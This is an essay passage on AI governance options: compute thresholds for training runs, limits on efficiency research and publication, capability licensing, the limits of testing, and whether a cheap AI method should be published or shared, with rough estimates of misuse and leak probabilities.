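Governments could set the limit low enough to cover a small team. An H100 running at nanochat's speed does about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP a year, so governments would have to track every group of about 90 such chips to stop anyone from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up more than 200,000 groups of that size. If the brain's computation is at the low end of the estimates, a single H100 could do a lifetime's worth in 11 months, and governments would have to track individual chips and perhaps gaming cards too.

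Such a limit would affect many people who have no interest in general intelligence. A ban on training runs above 10²³ FLOP would have prevented OpenAI from training GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers also use chips for other work, such as predicting the weather or designing drugs, so inspectors would need to know what each group of chips was being used for. That would be expensive and intrusive, and a country that refused to take part could attract researchers from other countries.

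Better methods would weaken even a low limit, so governments that wanted it to last would also have to restrict research on efficiency. But the experiments behind the transformer and Muon needed only eight chips. To stop discoveries like these, a government would have to supervise people who look like any other programmers and decide in advance which ideas were dangerous. Even that might only delay a discovery, since someone in another country could have the same idea.

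Restricting publication alone would be less intrusive. Outsiders would find it harder to collect the pieces of a new method from other people's papers, as Karpathy did for nanochat. But frontier developers already publish little about their best methods, so the restriction would mostly affect universities and small companies. It would also make it harder for independent researchers to notice that a new method was unsafe. If a company discovered the core, secrecy would help the company keep its lead and make it harder for the public to learn what it had.

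A government could instead regulate what a system can do, regardless of what it took to train it. It might require a licence for any system that can carry out AI research without help or find serious flaws in software. This rule wouldn't weaken as training became more efficient, and it would cover unusually capable small systems. But a government can test a system only after someone has trained it, and by then a thief could have copied it. A small team could also avoid the rule by keeping its system private, whereas chips leave traces such as purchases and electricity bills.

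Tests can also miss abilities. Cheap additions like s1's can improve a finished model, so a system that passed a safety test could become more dangerous soon afterwards. A brain-like learner might do badly on every test of a subject it hadn't studied, then learn the subject within days. Testers would have to measure how quickly it learned as well as what it already knew.

If the team published its core, nobody would have to steal it, independent researchers could look for dangers, and the team couldn't use it to gain power over everyone else. But the team could never take it back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and restricting such ideas highly contested, and don't take a side. They note that the answer may depend on the idea, since a method that improves medical reasoning carries different risks from one that helps people make weapons.

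Publication wouldn't make everyone equally powerful either, because frontier developers would still have far more chips. That might help if they used some of them for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers did. It would help less against dangers that are easier to cause than to prevent.

The case against publication is strongest if the core is both dangerous and cheap to run. Suppose 10,000 groups can use it, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63% a year. If only 100 groups could use it, the chance would be 1%, but those groups would have a great deal of power over everyone else. If the core needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the cost would limit the number of users without any rule. A cheap core would have no such limit, so it would most need containing and be the hardest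 to contain.

The team could also share the idea with a few developers and governments and publish it later, once they had prepared defences. The delay couldn't last long if many people knew. If 100 people knew and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the idea in any month, the chance of a leak would be about 45% within six months and 70% within a year. A team that wanted more time would have to tell fewer people, and so would have less help preparing.
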